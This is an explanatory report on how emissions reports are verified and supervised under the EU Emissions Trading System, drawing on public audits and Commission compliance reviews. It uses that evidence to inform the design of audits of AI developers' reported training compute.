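# Evidence on the quality of verification under the EU Emissions Trading System, and what it predicts for audits of AI training compute

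## How emissions are verified in the EU trading system

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is a carbon market that has run since 2005. Power stations, factories, airlines and, more recently, shipping companies must hand in ("surrender") one allowance for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. Each company, called an operator, measures and reports its own emissions, and it saves money on every tonne it leaves out. The operator must therefore hire an accredited private body, called a verifier, to check the report before it counts. Because the reported figure determines how many allowances the operator must surrender, the system depends on the quality of the verifier's work.

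Compute audits are independent checks of the computing power that AI developers report using to train their models. Designers of these audits look to the EU ETS because accredited private firms there already check a physical quantity that companies measure themselves and would often prefer to understate. The system covers thirty countries and has run for two decades, long enough to provide evidence of how such checks succeed and fail.

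### One installation's year

An imaginary paper mill burns natural gas and coal and emits about 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Before the year starts, the mill needs a greenhouse gas permit, which includes a monitoring plan setting out how it will measure or calculate its emissions. The competent authority, the national or regional public body that enforces the system, has to approve the plan before monitoring begins, according to the European Commission's *Annual compliance cycle*. The plan lists the fuels, emission sources and meters, and the factors used to convert fuel quantities into carbon dioxide emissions.

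From 1 January to 31 December the mill follows the plan. It reads the gas meter, weighs the coal, and multiplies each quantity by factors for energy and carbon content. (Some installations measure the gas in the chimney instead.) If the mill takes on a new fuel or loses a source of data, it has to tell the authority. In Ireland, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accepts these notices throughout the year. In early 2026 the mill adds up its emissions in an annual emissions report.

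The mill also chooses and pays its verifier. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) sets the rules for the verifier's work. Before signing, the verifier must judge whether it has people who understand this kind of plant and how many hours the job needs. The contract must let it charge for more hours if the data turn out to be more complicated than expected or if errors are found. This sensibly guards against fixed fees that leave no time to investigate problems, but it also means the mill pays more when its verifier pursues one.

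Impartiality rules bar a verifier from owning the operator, belonging to it, or having helped to write its monitoring plan or emissions report. Under the consolidated rules of the European Commission (2025), a lead auditor who has verified the same installation for five consecutive years must take a three-year break from verifying it. The firm can keep the client by sending a different lead auditor, provided it considers the risk to its impartiality and takes steps to reduce it. The five-year count for installations began only in 2021, so the first compulsory breaks fell due around 2026, and nearly all the evidence on verifiers' work predates them.

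The verifier begins with a risk analysis. It estimates how likely each figure in the report is to be wrong before anybody checks it (inherent risk). A reading from a legally controlled gas meter is fairly safe, while the carbon content of coal is riskier because it depends on how workers take samples and how a laboratory analyses them. The verifier then estimates how likely the mill's own controls are to miss an error (control risk). It can do little about either risk during the job, but it can lower the chance that its own tests miss an error that matters (detection risk) by testing more. The weaker the mill's data and controls look, the more the verifier has to sample. It must revise the plan when new risks appear, but it will only notice the ones its tests happen to touch, so a poor risk analysis at the start can undermine the rest of the verification.

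The verifier uses ordinary audit tests. It looks for odd jumps from earlier years, traces reported figures back to the original readings, compares them with outside data and redoes the arithmetic. If a sampled figure is wrong, the verifier asks the mill for the cause and decides whether to enlarge the sample.

The verifier also visits the mill to see the meters working, interview staff and confirm that no boiler or fuel is missing from the report. That last check is arguably the most valuable part of the visit, because sampling the mill's own records cannot reveal a source they leave out. The verifier may skip the annual visit to a plant that burns only natural gas through a legally controlled meter and uses standard factors, if the authority agrees. For installations with low emissions, it does not need that agreement. But it must visit the first time it verifies a site, after significant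 changes to the monitoring plan, and whenever it has not been there in the previous two years. A video visit to an installation can replace a physical one only in extraordinary circumstances and with the authority's approval, and someone must then go in person without undue delay.

The verifier may find a misstatement (an omission, misrepresentation or error in the data) or a non-conformity (a departure from the approved plan). It reports either to the mill, which must correct the problem, however small. The verifier may not approve a report if the remaining errors are material, meaning that they exceed 5% of reported emissions, or 2% at the largest installations. For the paper mill, 5% is 10,000 tonnes. The verifier can also treat a smaller error as material if its nature or circumstances justify that. Its opinion must give reasonable assurance, which the European Commission defines as "a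 high but not absolute level of assurance" that the report is free of material misstatement.

A reviewer who took no part in the work then goes through the file, and the verifier issues its verification report. The verifier can find the emissions report satisfactory, or it can withhold approval because material errors remain, because it could not get enough evidence, or because non-conformities leave the figures too unclear to judge. The verification report must describe the misstatements and non-conformities that the mill did not correct. Any that the mill fixed need only appear in the internal verification documentation, the verifier's fuller record of its work. An outside researcher therefore cannot tell from a clean verification report whether the mill made no errors, the verifier caught them all, or the verifier missed them.

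The mill sends both reports to the competent authority by 31 March 2026. The authority can review them, inspect the mill and ask to see the verifier's internal documentation. If the verification report lists unresolved errors, non-conformities or recommendations, the mill must also send the authority an improvement report, which the EPA asks for by 30 June. By 30 September the mill must surrender allowances equal to its verified emissions. If it surrenders too few, it pays a penalty for each tonne not covered, and the authority publishes the mill's name. The penalty is €100 per tonne and rises every year with consumer prices. The mill must still surrender the missing allowances after paying it.

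The penalty depends only on the verified figure. Suppose the mill left out 15,000 tonnes, well above the materiality threshold, and the verifier missed it. The mill would surrender 185,000 allowances, the EU's registry would list it as fully compliant, and it would pay no penalty unless somebody checked the report again.

### Who watches the verifier

A national accreditation body examines verifiers before they may work and can suspend or withdraw their accreditation if they break the rules. The accreditation body must be independent of the verifiers and separate from the competent authority. An accreditation certificate lasts at most five years. Every year, assessors must visit the verifier's offices, read a representative sample of its internal verification documentation and watch some of its staff at work. European Accreditation's *EA document for accreditation of Verification Bodies*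 (2022) gives assessors in all countries a common basis for this, and accreditation bodies are also regularly evaluated by their peers abroad.

It is less certain how much this supervision reveals. Staff know when an assessor is watching, so a witnessed verification is better evidence of their ability than of their usual work. The files are probably more informative, but they contain only the errors that the verifier noticed.

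The accreditation body licenses verifiers and checks how they work, but it does not itself establish whether a plant's figures are right. The competent authority receives the emissions reports and can inspect the plants, so the two must exchange information on a fixed calendar. By 15 November each verifier tells its accreditation body which sites it will verify, when, and with which staff. By 31 December the accreditation body sends the authority its programme of checks on those verifiers, and by 1 June a summary of the results, including any complaints and what it did about them. Each year the authority must tell the accreditation body what it learned about verifiers from checking reports, inspecting operators or reading internal verification documentation. If the authority has found a verifier in breach of the rules, the accreditation body must treat that information as a complaint and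 respond within three months.

This exchange sometimes has to cross a border, because countries must recognise one another's accreditations. For example, a verifier accredited in Germany can check a mill in Portugal. The Portuguese authority then sees any poor report, but it is the German accreditation body that can suspend the verifier.

### The phases and the regulations

The EU ETS has had four phases: 2005–07, 2008–12, 2013–20 and the current one, which began in 2021. During the first two, no detailed verification law applied directly in every country. In 2005 European Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, began to develop specific rules for accrediting verifiers, but countries could still organise verification in their own ways.

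*Commission Regulation (EU) No 600/2012* (2012) set common rules for verification and for the accreditation of verifiers, starting with emissions from 1 January 2013. Before then, verifiers worked under differing national arrangements, so evidence from those years, including the weaknesses that public auditors found, is a weaker guide to how the present system performs.

Evidence from 2013 onwards is easier to compare across years. Regulation 2018/2067 replaced the 2012 regulation for emissions from 2019 onwards, but it kept the definitions of misstatement, materiality level and reasonable assurance almost word for word. Its main addition was verification of the data that determine how many free allowances an installation receives.

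*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1321* (2024) amended the rules again. Verification reports must now state whether a site visit was virtual, why, and when someone last visited in person, because the Commission had found that authorities and accreditation bodies needed this information to monitor virtual visits. The amendment also extended verification to municipal waste incinerators and to a separate trading system for fuels used in buildings and road transport. It relaxed the conditions for virtual visits to airlines, which keep most of their data in automated systems.

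A further amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025), goes further towards automation for one type of report, in which airlines now state the non-CO2 climate effects of their flights. If an approved IT tool fills in this report and the airline does not change the input data, the report counts as verified after automated checks. An airline that supplies its own data or calculations still needs a verifier.

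The EU now also uses accredited verifiers for imports. Under its carbon border levy, in force since 1 January 2026, they check the emissions embedded in goods such as steel and cement, according to European Accreditation.

### What verification quality means

Verification quality can mean several things, including three that could in principle be measured. The detection rate is how often verifiers find a material error when the report they receive contains one. The false approval rate is the share of approved reports that are materially wrong. Agreement is how often two verifiers would reach the same opinion given the same report and evidence.

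The false approval rate can be low even when verifiers detect few errors, because it also depends on how many errors operators make. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 operators give their reports to verifiers and 50 of the reports contain material errors. The verifiers catch 30, the operators correct those, and all 1,000 reports are approved, including 20 that are still wrong. The detection rate is 60% and the false approval rate is 2%. Now suppose a second group of 1,000 operators is more careful, so only 10 of their reports contain material errors, and their verifiers catch none of them. The false approval rate is 1%, half that of the first group, although the detection rate is zero.

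| Invented example | Reports with material errors | Errors caught | Detection rate | False approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless operators, fairly competent verifiers | 50 of 1,000 | 30 | 60% | 2% |
| Careful operators, useless verifiers | 10 of 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 1% |

Agreement between verifiers matters because the operator chooses the verifier. If some verifiers are stricter than others, a company with something to hide can look for a lenient one, and an honest company's result will depend partly on which one it hires. High agreement is not enough by itself, because two verifiers who approve everything also agree perfectly.

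No source measures all three of the verifiers' detection rate, their false approval rate, and their agreement with one another. To calculate a detection rate, a researcher has to know which errors were in the reports before verification, and the verifiers' own files omit any errors they missed. Estimating the false approval rate requires rechecking a random sample of approved reports thoroughly enough to find what the verifier did not. Measuring agreement would require two verifiers to do the same job independently, but an operator that needs only one approval has no reason to pay for a second.

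## Public auditors: the European Court of Auditors and national audit offices

Public auditors can read files that researchers rarely see, including the reports that verifiers write for the authorities. The European Court of Auditors did this for the EU ETS in *The integrity and implementation of the EU ETS* (Special Report 6/2015), which is probably the most detailed public audit of what authorities did with verifiers' work. Even so, only eight of its 97 numbered paragraphs are directly about verifiers. Much of the rest deals with the security of the allowance market, where tax fraud alone had cost governments over €5 billion, according to the carbon-market news service Carbon Pulse.

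### What the auditors could see

The auditors examined whether the Commission and the member countries had run the system properly in its second phase, from 2008 to 2012. They looked at factories and power stations but not airlines, which joined only in 2012.

The Court's auditors picked seven countries based on the volume and type of their emissions. They visited the authorities in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and the UK, and took written evidence from Greece and Spain. They tested the authorities' files on 150 installations in the seven countries, a little over 1% of the more than 11,000 in the system. They also analysed data from the EU's transaction log, which records transfers of allowances and whether operators surrendered enough of them. They did not inspect any of the installations, because the Court had no right of access to them.

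The auditors could therefore tell whether a file contained a usable verification report and whether anybody had acted on it, but not whether the emissions figure was right. Their audit gives neither a detection rate nor a false approval rate. Even if an audit of this size had remeasured emissions at 150 randomly chosen plants and found no material errors, it could have shown with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 2% of approved reports were materially wrong, or about 220 a year in a system of 11,000 installations.

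### The plans that verifiers checked against

The audit starts with the monitoring plans, which come before the verifier's work. If a plan is poor, even a careful verifier can approve a poor figure.

The European Court of Auditors found weak procedures for approving these plans in most of the countries it audited. France had no national method for analysing and approving them, and two inspectors in the same region could handle them differently. Local authorities in Poland checked only the basic elements on paper, not whether the data were reliable or whether the plan matched the plant.

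In Germany, the federal states defined an installation differently. One state could issue a single permit for a whole industrial site where another would issue several. This mattered because an installation's size could determine whether the EU ETS covered it. Some states also approved only the parts of a plan that departed from the EU guidelines, until a federal court ruling in 2010 led them to harmonise their procedures.

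Spain, Italy and Greece were up to two years late in approving plants' monitoring plans, and formally approved some only in 2010. The authorities said they had too little time to turn the Commission's guidelines for the second phase, adopted in July 2007, into national rules before monitoring began. For the first two years of the phase, verifiers of the plants approved in 2010 presumably had to work from plans that no authority had formally approved.

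The work was also split between offices. In Germany, France and Poland, regional or local bodies usually helped approve the plans, while a national authority usually took the lead on emissions reports. The officials who knew a plant best probably often did not receive the verifier's opinion on it.

### What verifiers told the authorities

Verification reports had no common template during the second phase, and their formats varied a lot. The auditors could not always tell clearly what a verifier had found or concluded. Some reports described problems only briefly, and some did not properly follow up problems from earlier years.

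In most of the countries, the auditors saw that verifiers had repeated some findings from one year to the next without adequately explaining the reasons or what had happened since. For example, an operator had not used the required data in its calculations, had not calibrated its meters or scales on time, or had used a laboratory without the right accreditation. In most countries, the auditors found no evidence that the authority had acted on these repeated findings.

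An overdue calibration can let a plant underreport its emissions for years. Suppose the paper mill's coal accounts for 150,000 of its 200,000 tonnes of emissions, and its scale reads 3% too low. The mill then leaves out 4,500 tonnes a year. That is well below the materiality threshold of 10,000 tonnes, so the verifier could note the missing calibration and still approve the report. If the authority failed to make the mill fix its scale during a five-year phase, the mill would avoid surrendering 22,500 allowances, even though the verifier had done its job by flagging the problem every year.

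The auditors also found many reports that listed no problems, even where the plant was large and complex or there was little experience of monitoring emissions for the EU ETS. One such report means little, but a large number is more suspicious because large, complex plants have more meters, fuels and samples that can go wrong.

| Country visited | Verifiers' findings and what happened to them | EU ETS inspections of plants |
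| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | Standard electronic form with a clear opinion, but no detail on the verifier's work and no text fields for recommendations or last year's findings | None by the authority alone; regional officials sometimes accompanied verifiers |
| France | Statements whose content varied by verifier; some verifiers never listed problems in them | None |
| Italy | Standard templates; most reports listed no findings | None |
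| Poland | The authority cross-checked emissions in a database but did not follow up verifiers' findings | None |
| UK | Most reports listed findings | About 5% of installations in 2008, falling to about 1% in 2012 |

The contrast between Italy and the UK is hard to interpret. British plants might have had more problems, British verifiers might have looked harder, or they might have written down small points that Italian verifiers settled by telephone. The auditors treated the difference as a sign of inconsistent reporting, and the evidence does not support a more specific explanation. The difference does show that a standard template is not enough to produce consistent reports, because Italian law already prescribed one.

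The French evidence is stronger because it comes from comparing two records of the same verification. Some verifiers never reported any problems in the statements they sent to the authority, even when their own internal reports contained findings. An authority that read only the statements would have thought these plants had no problems. Some findings may have been left out because the operator corrected the problem before the verifier signed. The auditors did not say how many of the missing findings were still unresolved, or how many verifiers left findings out.

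### The Italian change of verifier

One Italian file illustrates the concern about companies choosing their own auditors. For the first three years, a verifier reported many findings at a plant. The public auditors could not tell from the file whether or how the operator had resolved them all, or whether the authority had stepped in. For the 2010 reporting year, the operator hired a different verifier, which reported no findings.

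The obvious explanation is that the operator tired of a strict verifier and replaced it with a lenient one. The operator was free to switch and had a motive, since fewer findings mean less work and perhaps fewer allowances to surrender. The sequence is also what one would expect if operators choose verifiers for their leniency.

But the same sequence could have several other explanations. The operator may have fixed its problems by 2010. It may have changed verifier for a lower price, and the new firm may have missed problems because it did not know the plant. The first verifier may have listed points that most of its competitors would have left out. The auditors cited the case as one of several examples of inconsistent reporting, and did not accuse the operator of shopping around for a lenient verifier.

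The case is weaker evidence that the operator was looking for leniency than it looks, because most Italian reports in the sample listed no findings. An operator that left a strict verifier for any reason was therefore likely to end up with one that reported nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 25% of operators that leave a strict verifier are looking for leniency, and that 95% of those get a clean report. The other operators get one 80% of the time, because clean reports are common in Italy. A clean report then raises the probability that the operator was looking for leniency from 25% to only about 28%.

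That calculation assumes that the state of the plant does not affect the chance of a clean report. If the plant still had serious problems in 2010, an ordinary new verifier should have noticed some of them. If such a verifier would give this plant a clean report only 30% of the time, the same clean report raises the probability of shopping from 25% to about 51%. The case is therefore much stronger evidence of shopping if the problems were still there, but the auditors could not establish from the file whether they were.

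The auditors also reviewed 150 files covering several years each, and they presumably chose this one because it stood out. Among that many files, a few striking sequences would turn up even if no operator ever shopped for a lenient verifier. Testing this properly would mean following many operators to see whether they switch verifiers more often after critical reports than after clean ones, and whether findings fall more after a switch than at similar plants that kept their verifier. Experiments can go further by changing who picks and pays the auditor.

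Even if the operator had good reasons to switch verifiers, the file reflects badly on the authority, which had received three years of warnings about a plant and then a clean report from a new verifier. The auditors found no sign in the file that the authority had acted. It could have asked both verifiers for their internal reports and the operator for proof of repairs, which might have settled the matter in a few days.

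### Who was checking the verifiers

All seven countries had some way of approving verifiers before operators could hire them. In six, an accreditation or recognition body did this. In Italy, the national authority did it itself. It kept a list of 23 recognised verifiers but did not regularly assess the quality of their work or supervise it.

The authorities relied heavily on verifiers for assurance that the emissions reports were right. None of them specifically checked the quality and content of verification reports, because they thought the accreditation bodies were responsible for that. The guidelines at the time also let authorities ask verifiers for their internal reports, but according to the European Court of Auditors, none of the seven countries did so to assess the verifiers' work.

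The accreditation bodies could not easily do this job alone, because only the authorities had direct and complete access to the verified emissions reports. In Germany, Poland and the UK, the auditors found that accreditation bodies and authorities did not cooperate enough or regularly exchange information about the quality of verification reports. An authority might therefore hold many suspiciously clean reports from one verifier without informing the body that could withdraw the verifier's accreditation.

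The auditors blamed this partly on the second-phase guidelines, which contained little on accreditation or quality control and did not require authorities to take part in reviewing verifiers' work. That seems fair, but Italy's case suggests that the division of labour was only part of the problem. A single committee there was responsible for both the reporting cycle and the list of verifiers, and it still did not regularly review the verifiers' work.

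Verifiers' independence was another weak point. No country required operators or verifiers to rotate. In France and Poland, the auditors found verifiers that had also drawn up the monitoring plan for the same installation, or done related work such as inspecting plants for the authority. A verifier that wrote the plan has a reason not to criticise it, and may miss whatever it left out the first time. The auditors called these situations potential conflicts of interest but did not say how common they were.

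The last safeguard was for the authority to visit the plant. Neither the ETS Directive nor the guidelines required this, and of the five countries the auditors visited, only the UK inspected plants itself for the EU ETS. Officials in Germany, France and Poland often went to the same plants to enforce pollution or waste laws, which they considered more important, but they did not look at EU ETS questions on those visits.

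British inspections fell from about 5% of installations in 2008, or roughly one visit per plant every 20 years, to about 1% in 2012, or roughly one every 100 years. An authority can do better than these averages suggest by inspecting the riskiest plants. However, an operator considering whether to understate its emissions would hardly have worried about an inspection, so nearly all the deterrence had to come from the verifier.

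The Commission was not well placed to notice these gaps. It had no clear mandate to inspect what countries were doing. Article 21 of the ETS Directive requires each country to send the Commission a yearly report on how it applies the system. Italy sent none for 2010, 2011 or 2012, and France sent its report for 2012 only after the auditors asked for it. The Commission did not properly track which reports had arrived, and throughout the second phase it did not publish the yearly summary that the directive required. In 2009 it set up a forum where authorities could compare their methods, but on average fewer than six attended each meeting.

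The auditors concluded that member countries had not harmonised their systems for monitoring, reporting and verification well enough or applied them effectively. They recommended that the Commission consider further changes to the rules and require authorities to improve enforcement. They told the countries to set up effective controls, including inspections, and to improve information exchange between authorities and accreditation bodies.

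### The replies from the Commission and the Council

The Commission accepted both of the auditors' recommendations to it on monitoring and verification. Its main defence was that most of the criticism was out of date. It had already adopted new rules for emissions from 2013, which addressed many of the points in the audit. At the start of its regulation, the European Commission (2012) said that verifiers must have the technical competence to do their work "in an independent and impartial manner". The rules that follow are much more specific than the old guidelines.

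Some of the fixes closely match the auditors' findings. Verification reports now have compulsory contents and a common template with a space for recommendations. The Commission agreed that nobody had properly evaluated verifiers' findings in the second phase, and pointed to the improvement reports that operators must now send. It also agreed that a verifier should not check a plan it helped to write, and said the new regulation explicitly covered this.

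The improvement report is a good remedy when authorities ignore verifiers' findings. It helps much less when verifiers fail to report problems, because a clean verification report does not trigger an improvement report. If the new rules had applied to the Italian plant, the authority would probably have had to deal with the first verifier's findings, but the operator would not have had to do anything further once the second verifier gave it a clean report.

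The Commission relied on accreditation bodies to deal with findings missing from verifiers' reports. It said that these bodies must now supervise verifiers continuously and should look out for anomalies, such as a verifier that never reports non-conformities or recommendations, or one whose internal documentation doesn't match the report it issues. The auditors had found the second anomaly in France. This supervision could work well, provided that assessors choose the files themselves and compare enough of them. Even then, it is much less likely to expose a verifier that did not look for problems than one that found them and left them out of its report.

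The reply did not address the auditors' point about rotation, and the five-year count for lead auditors at installations did not begin until six years after the audit was published.

The main disagreement was about how much an authority should check for itself. The Commission accepted that it was reasonable to expect some control over verified reports, but noted that the law did not require it. It argued that repeating the whole verification would be counterproductive and add costs, and that verifiers were more competent at verification than regulators. It similarly argued that authorities should be free to decide where inspection visits were most useful and should avoid duplicating the verifier's role.

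The auditors had criticised authorities for not reading the internal files they were entitled to see and for almost never visiting a plant. They had not asked for a second full verification of every plant, which the Commission was right to call wasteful. An authority could thoroughly repeat the verification at a random 1% of its plants. It would then learn how often verifiers approve wrong figures, which supervision by an accreditation body cannot reveal. The argument about competence also counts against relying on verifiers, because an authority that cannot judge their work cannot tell when it is bad.

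The Commission also defended the system by citing its high compliance rate. This rate measures whether operators surrender enough allowances for the emissions they report, not whether the reports are accurate, so the paper mill that left out 15,000 tonnes would count as compliant. Allowances covered about 99% of emissions each year, which the Commission took as proof that the €100 penalty deterred operators. The auditors also described compliance with the duty to surrender allowances as very high.

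The national governments largely sided with the Commission. The Council of the European Union's *Special Report No 06/2015 from the European Court of Auditors* (2015) sets out the conclusions their ministers adopted in October 2015. The ministers welcomed the audit and noted that many of the improvements made since 2013 addressed its concerns. They said the stronger rules on verification and accreditation "should lead to improved implementation during phase 3". The audit had criticised these governments' own authorities, so their agreement adds little independent support for the Commission's position.

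That sentence was also a forecast, because the Commission could show that it had changed the rules but had little experience yet of whether authorities and verifiers behaved differently. Operators had to submit their first reports under the new rules in early 2014, and the auditors sent the Commission their preliminary findings in January 2015, according to the Council of the European Union's *Special Report No 6/2015 "The integrity and implementation of the EU ETS"* (2015). Ecofys and Ricardo-AEA's *Fourth ETS MRAV* (2016), a consultants' review of monitoring, reporting, accreditation and verification for the Commission, looked at practice in that first cycle.

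The audit does seem to have had some influence on inspections. Later guidance from the European Commission cites the auditors' call for more of them and describes inspections as widely accepted best practice. In it, the Commission tells authorities they are "well-advised to exercise further control" and that inspections should supplement the verifiers' work without overlapping with it. The guidance also confirms that the ETS Directive and the regulations under it still do not require inspections.

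### Later audits

Five years later the Court audited the EU ETS again, covering 2013 to 2019. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020) examines whether decisions on free allowances encouraged companies to cut their emissions. It does not examine whether the new verification rules worked, although the audit would have been a good opportunity to do so. The auditors consulted authorities in Czechia, Germany, Poland and Sweden, and surveyed the authorities in every EU country about benchmarks, the emission levels that determine how many free allowances a plant gets, and about the risk that companies would move production abroad.

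The auditors found that some industrial sectors received more free allowances than they needed to cover their emissions, and attributed this partly to poor data behind the first benchmarks. Those data are separate from the annual emissions reports, so the finding is only weak evidence about how well verifiers check those reports.

The national audit offices of Poland and several Nordic and Baltic countries jointly audited emissions trading around 2012, and the UK's National Audit Office reviewed the scheme in its early years. Both predate the common rules of 2013, and neither appears to have repeated verifiers' work at a random sample of plants.

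## The Commission's compliance reviews and differences between countries

The Commission already had a report on the new rules' first year when ministers predicted in 2015 that the rules would improve verification. *Fourth ETS MRAV Compliance Review* (Larkin, Sachweh and colleagues, 2015), written by consultants at Ecofys and Ricardo-AEA, examined how countries had handled emissions from 2013, which verifiers checked in early 2014. The Commission had run three earlier reviews since 2006, and the consultants used a similar method to make comparison easier.

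### How the fourth review worked

The consultants interviewed authorities, accreditation bodies and verifiers covering 31 countries: the 28 EU members at the time, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. They visited 14 countries and spoke to people in the other 17 by phone or video. Five interviewers first practised together by interviewing the German authorities, so they would all ask the questions the same way.

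Larkin and colleagues also read files on 150 installations and airlines, about five per country. Each installation's file included its permit, monitoring plan, emissions report and verification report. They used the files to confirm what people had told them in interviews, for example that operators used the right templates and filled them in completely. They chose the files to cover complex and high-emitting sectors such as steel, ceramics and aviation, and did not treat them as a statistical sample. They did not read verifiers' internal documentation or remeasure any emissions, so the review gives neither a detection rate nor a false approval rate.

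The main weakness of this design is that the people interviewed were describing their own work to consultants hired by the Commission, which could follow up with any country that fell short. The consultants tried to word their questions to encourage honest answers without implying that breaking the rules was acceptable, which is hard to do. Most people in that position would present their work in a good light. An authority that says it has no procedure for reviewing reports is therefore more believable than one that says its procedure works well.

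### What changed in verifiers' work

Most verifiers told Larkin and colleagues that the 2013 rules had brought general improvements, for example by putting all the requirements in one document and spelling out what operators had to provide. But roughly half reported no change in specific parts of the job. Larkin and colleagues sometimes counted verifiers and sometimes the countries they worked in, so the rows below have different totals.

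| Part of the job | Changed under the new rules | Unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks before signing a contract | 10 | 19 |
| Deciding how much time a job needs | 14 | 12 |
| Analysing the operator's activities and risks | 11 | 16 |
| Planning the verification, including sampling | 20 | 13 |

It is unclear why some verifiers changed nothing. Some probably met the new standard already. Verifiers from 21 countries, for example, said that an independent reviewer had checked their reports before the rules required it. Others may not have adapted. The answers from verifiers who did change something are fairly good evidence that the rules altered procedures, but they don't show that verifiers caught more errors.

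Ten verifiers said they had charged for extra hours, as their contracts must allow, and verifiers from 11 countries said the rules on time helped them justify those hours to clients. But about one in six implied that they would not feel able to charge more, even if the job needed more time and the contract allowed it. They mostly blamed competition and operators who refused to pay. Three others had changed how they allocated time without charging for the extra time.

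Suppose a verifier agrees to spend 60 hours on the paper mill and finds halfway through that the coal data need another 20. If it cannot charge for the extra hours, it has to work a third longer for the same fee or test less than it should. The review does not show which of these verifiers did when under price pressure. They had little to gain by admitting to the pressure, so the true share who feel it could well be higher than the share who reported it.

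Operators showed some signs of taking verifiers' findings more seriously. Of 28 answers on whether people now corrected errors more actively, 14 were positive, six reported no change, and eight said it was too early to tell.

### What verifiers missed

Larkin and colleagues concluded that the system seemed to be working well, but warned that "well-oiled processes do not necessarily always ensure that accuracy will prevail". They had seen some evidence of errors during the verification cycle, and of non-conformities that somebody should have found and resolved earlier. They did not count these cases or say how many were the fault of verifiers rather than the authorities that approved the monitoring plans.

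Some of the examples reflect well on the verifiers. In at least four countries, verifiers found breaches in monitoring plans, especially missing emission sources, that the authority had overlooked when it approved the plans. Eight authorities said that verifiers commonly recommended adding small sources, such as diesel generators. The consultants complained that operators should have corrected as many of these problems as possible before the verifier signed, instead of leaving them for an improvement report.

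Inspectors in six countries found missing emission sources, mostly very small ones such as backup fuels, and in three countries they found meters that did not match the monitoring plan. A verifier who walks around the plant should notice both problems, although the review does not report whether verifiers had already visited these plants. The missing emissions were probably tiny. If the paper mill's backup generator burned 5,000 litres of diesel a year, it would add about 13 tonnes to a total of 200,000. But site visits are meant to catch missing sources, and a verifier that overlooks a generator might also overlook something bigger.

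Many countries had found verifiers putting problems in the wrong category, for example confusing misstatements, non-conformities and recommendations. This matters because the authority often has only the verification report to go on. If the mill skips a calibration that its plan requires and the verifier lists this as a recommendation instead of a non-conformity, the authority could mistake a breach of the plan for a suggested improvement.

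Authorities in a few countries also said that verifiers had not visited, or might not have visited, offshore platforms and simple plants with low emissions. For 2013, the Commission's guidance allowed verifiers to skip site visits only for small airlines. The verifiers whom Larkin and colleagues interviewed did not mention these cases. They may not have skipped any visits themselves, but the interviews recorded only what people chose to say.

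In most countries, the authority had to replace the operator's figure with its own estimate for fewer than 1% of installations. The most common reason, given by 15 authorities, was that the operator had not submitted a verified report by the deadline. Seven authorities cited reports that broke the monitoring rules, and five cited verifications that broke the verification rules. The share of installations with replaced figures is not a false approval rate, because it includes cases where no verified report arrived on time and excludes violations that the authorities did not notice.

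### Supervision of the verifiers

The consultants saw some of the clearest improvement in accreditation. Nearly all accreditation bodies said they carried out the required yearly checks on their verifiers.

Accreditation bodies also refused third-phase accreditation, or limited it to a narrower range of work, for at least three firms that had verified emissions in the second phase, because the firms lacked the required competence. One body suspended a verifier that kept postponing the verification that the body's assessors were supposed to watch. These decisions are better evidence of real supervision than the descriptions of procedures, but it is hard to say how strict the accreditation bodies were without knowing the total number of applicants.

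In the first year, accreditation bodies issued certificates before their assessors had watched verifiers apply the new rules. Verifiers needed the certificates by December 2013, but assessors could not do so until the first reports came in a few weeks later. One accreditation body made its certificates conditional on the verifier passing the later observation.

According to Larkin and colleagues, all but one of the accreditation bodies assessed whether verifiers allowed enough time for each job, but their methods varied widely. A verifier with a lenient accreditation body can plan fewer hours and offer a lower price. Given what verifiers said about competition, this is probably the difference in supervision that most affects quality.

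The exchange of information with authorities worked moderately well. In 21 countries, the accreditation body sent its programme of planned checks on time, and the authorities considered 17 of these programmes sufficient. The review's chapter on accreditation gives these figures as 22 and 18. The programmes were often vague about when and where verifications would take place, because many operators hired their verifier after the November deadline for notifying the accreditation body. Verifiers usually sent better details later, but these did not always reach the authority.

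By the time of the interviews, two authorities had reported serious problems with a verifier to its accreditation body, and another eight had found problems but not yet reported them. So authorities in about a third of the countries had found problems with a verifier within months of the first reports under the new rules.

Another 18 had nothing to report, but this is weak evidence that their verifiers did well. Many authorities had not finished reviewing the year's reports, and some reviewed very few. Others were short of staff, or reluctant to complain until they had documented the case thoroughly. Because of this reluctance, an accreditation body may learn about clear cases late and may never learn about doubtful ones.

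### Verification across borders

Small countries often rely on foreign verifiers. All the verifiers now working in Ireland are accredited by other countries, according to the EPA's *ETS Monitoring, reporting and verification*. The Irish accreditation body has not accredited any verifiers and has an arrangement with its Dutch counterpart.

In 2014, much of the information that authorities needed about foreign verifiers never reached them. Larkin and colleagues found that, of the six countries relying on foreign accreditation bodies, none had received those bodies' programmes of planned checks and only one had received the yearly summary of results. At least two authorities did not know that they should get these documents. Five accreditation bodies said they had sent their programmes abroad, but not all the countries concerned reported receiving them. One authority thought it had no duty to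 report problems with its verifiers because they were accredited in another country.

Foreign verifiers sometimes had trouble competing. One accreditation body gave operators a list of the verifiers it had accredited, and operators mistook it for a complete list of the firms they could hire. A verifier reported that two countries had required it to have a local office, which EU rules do not require.

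Mutual recognition could in theory let verifiers look for the most lenient accreditation body, much as an operator might look for a lenient verifier. The consultants found no sign of this, as no verifier seemed to have gone abroad for accreditation that its own country could provide. They also saw no difference between countries in the quality of accreditation procedures, but this comparison relied mostly on people's descriptions of the procedures.

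### How scrutiny of the same report could differ

What happened after a verifier approved a report depended heavily on the country. Nine countries had no formal procedure for reviewing emissions and verification reports (the number is ten in the chapter on reporting). Officials in these countries did review reports, but they could do so differently from one another, and their methods could be lost when they left.

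Authorities in 23 countries checked every report for consistency. Those in at least six others checked fewer than half of their reports or none, and at least one checked none because it trusted the verifiers. Reading the verifiers' reports is one of the few ways an authority can test their work and learn whether that trust is reasonable.

The checks also varied. Twenty authorities compared the emissions report with the verification report, and 17 compared it with the monitoring plan. Seven used data on free allowances, and only three used sources such as inspection results. Comparing documents can reveal slips and contradictions, but not a boiler that all the documents omit.

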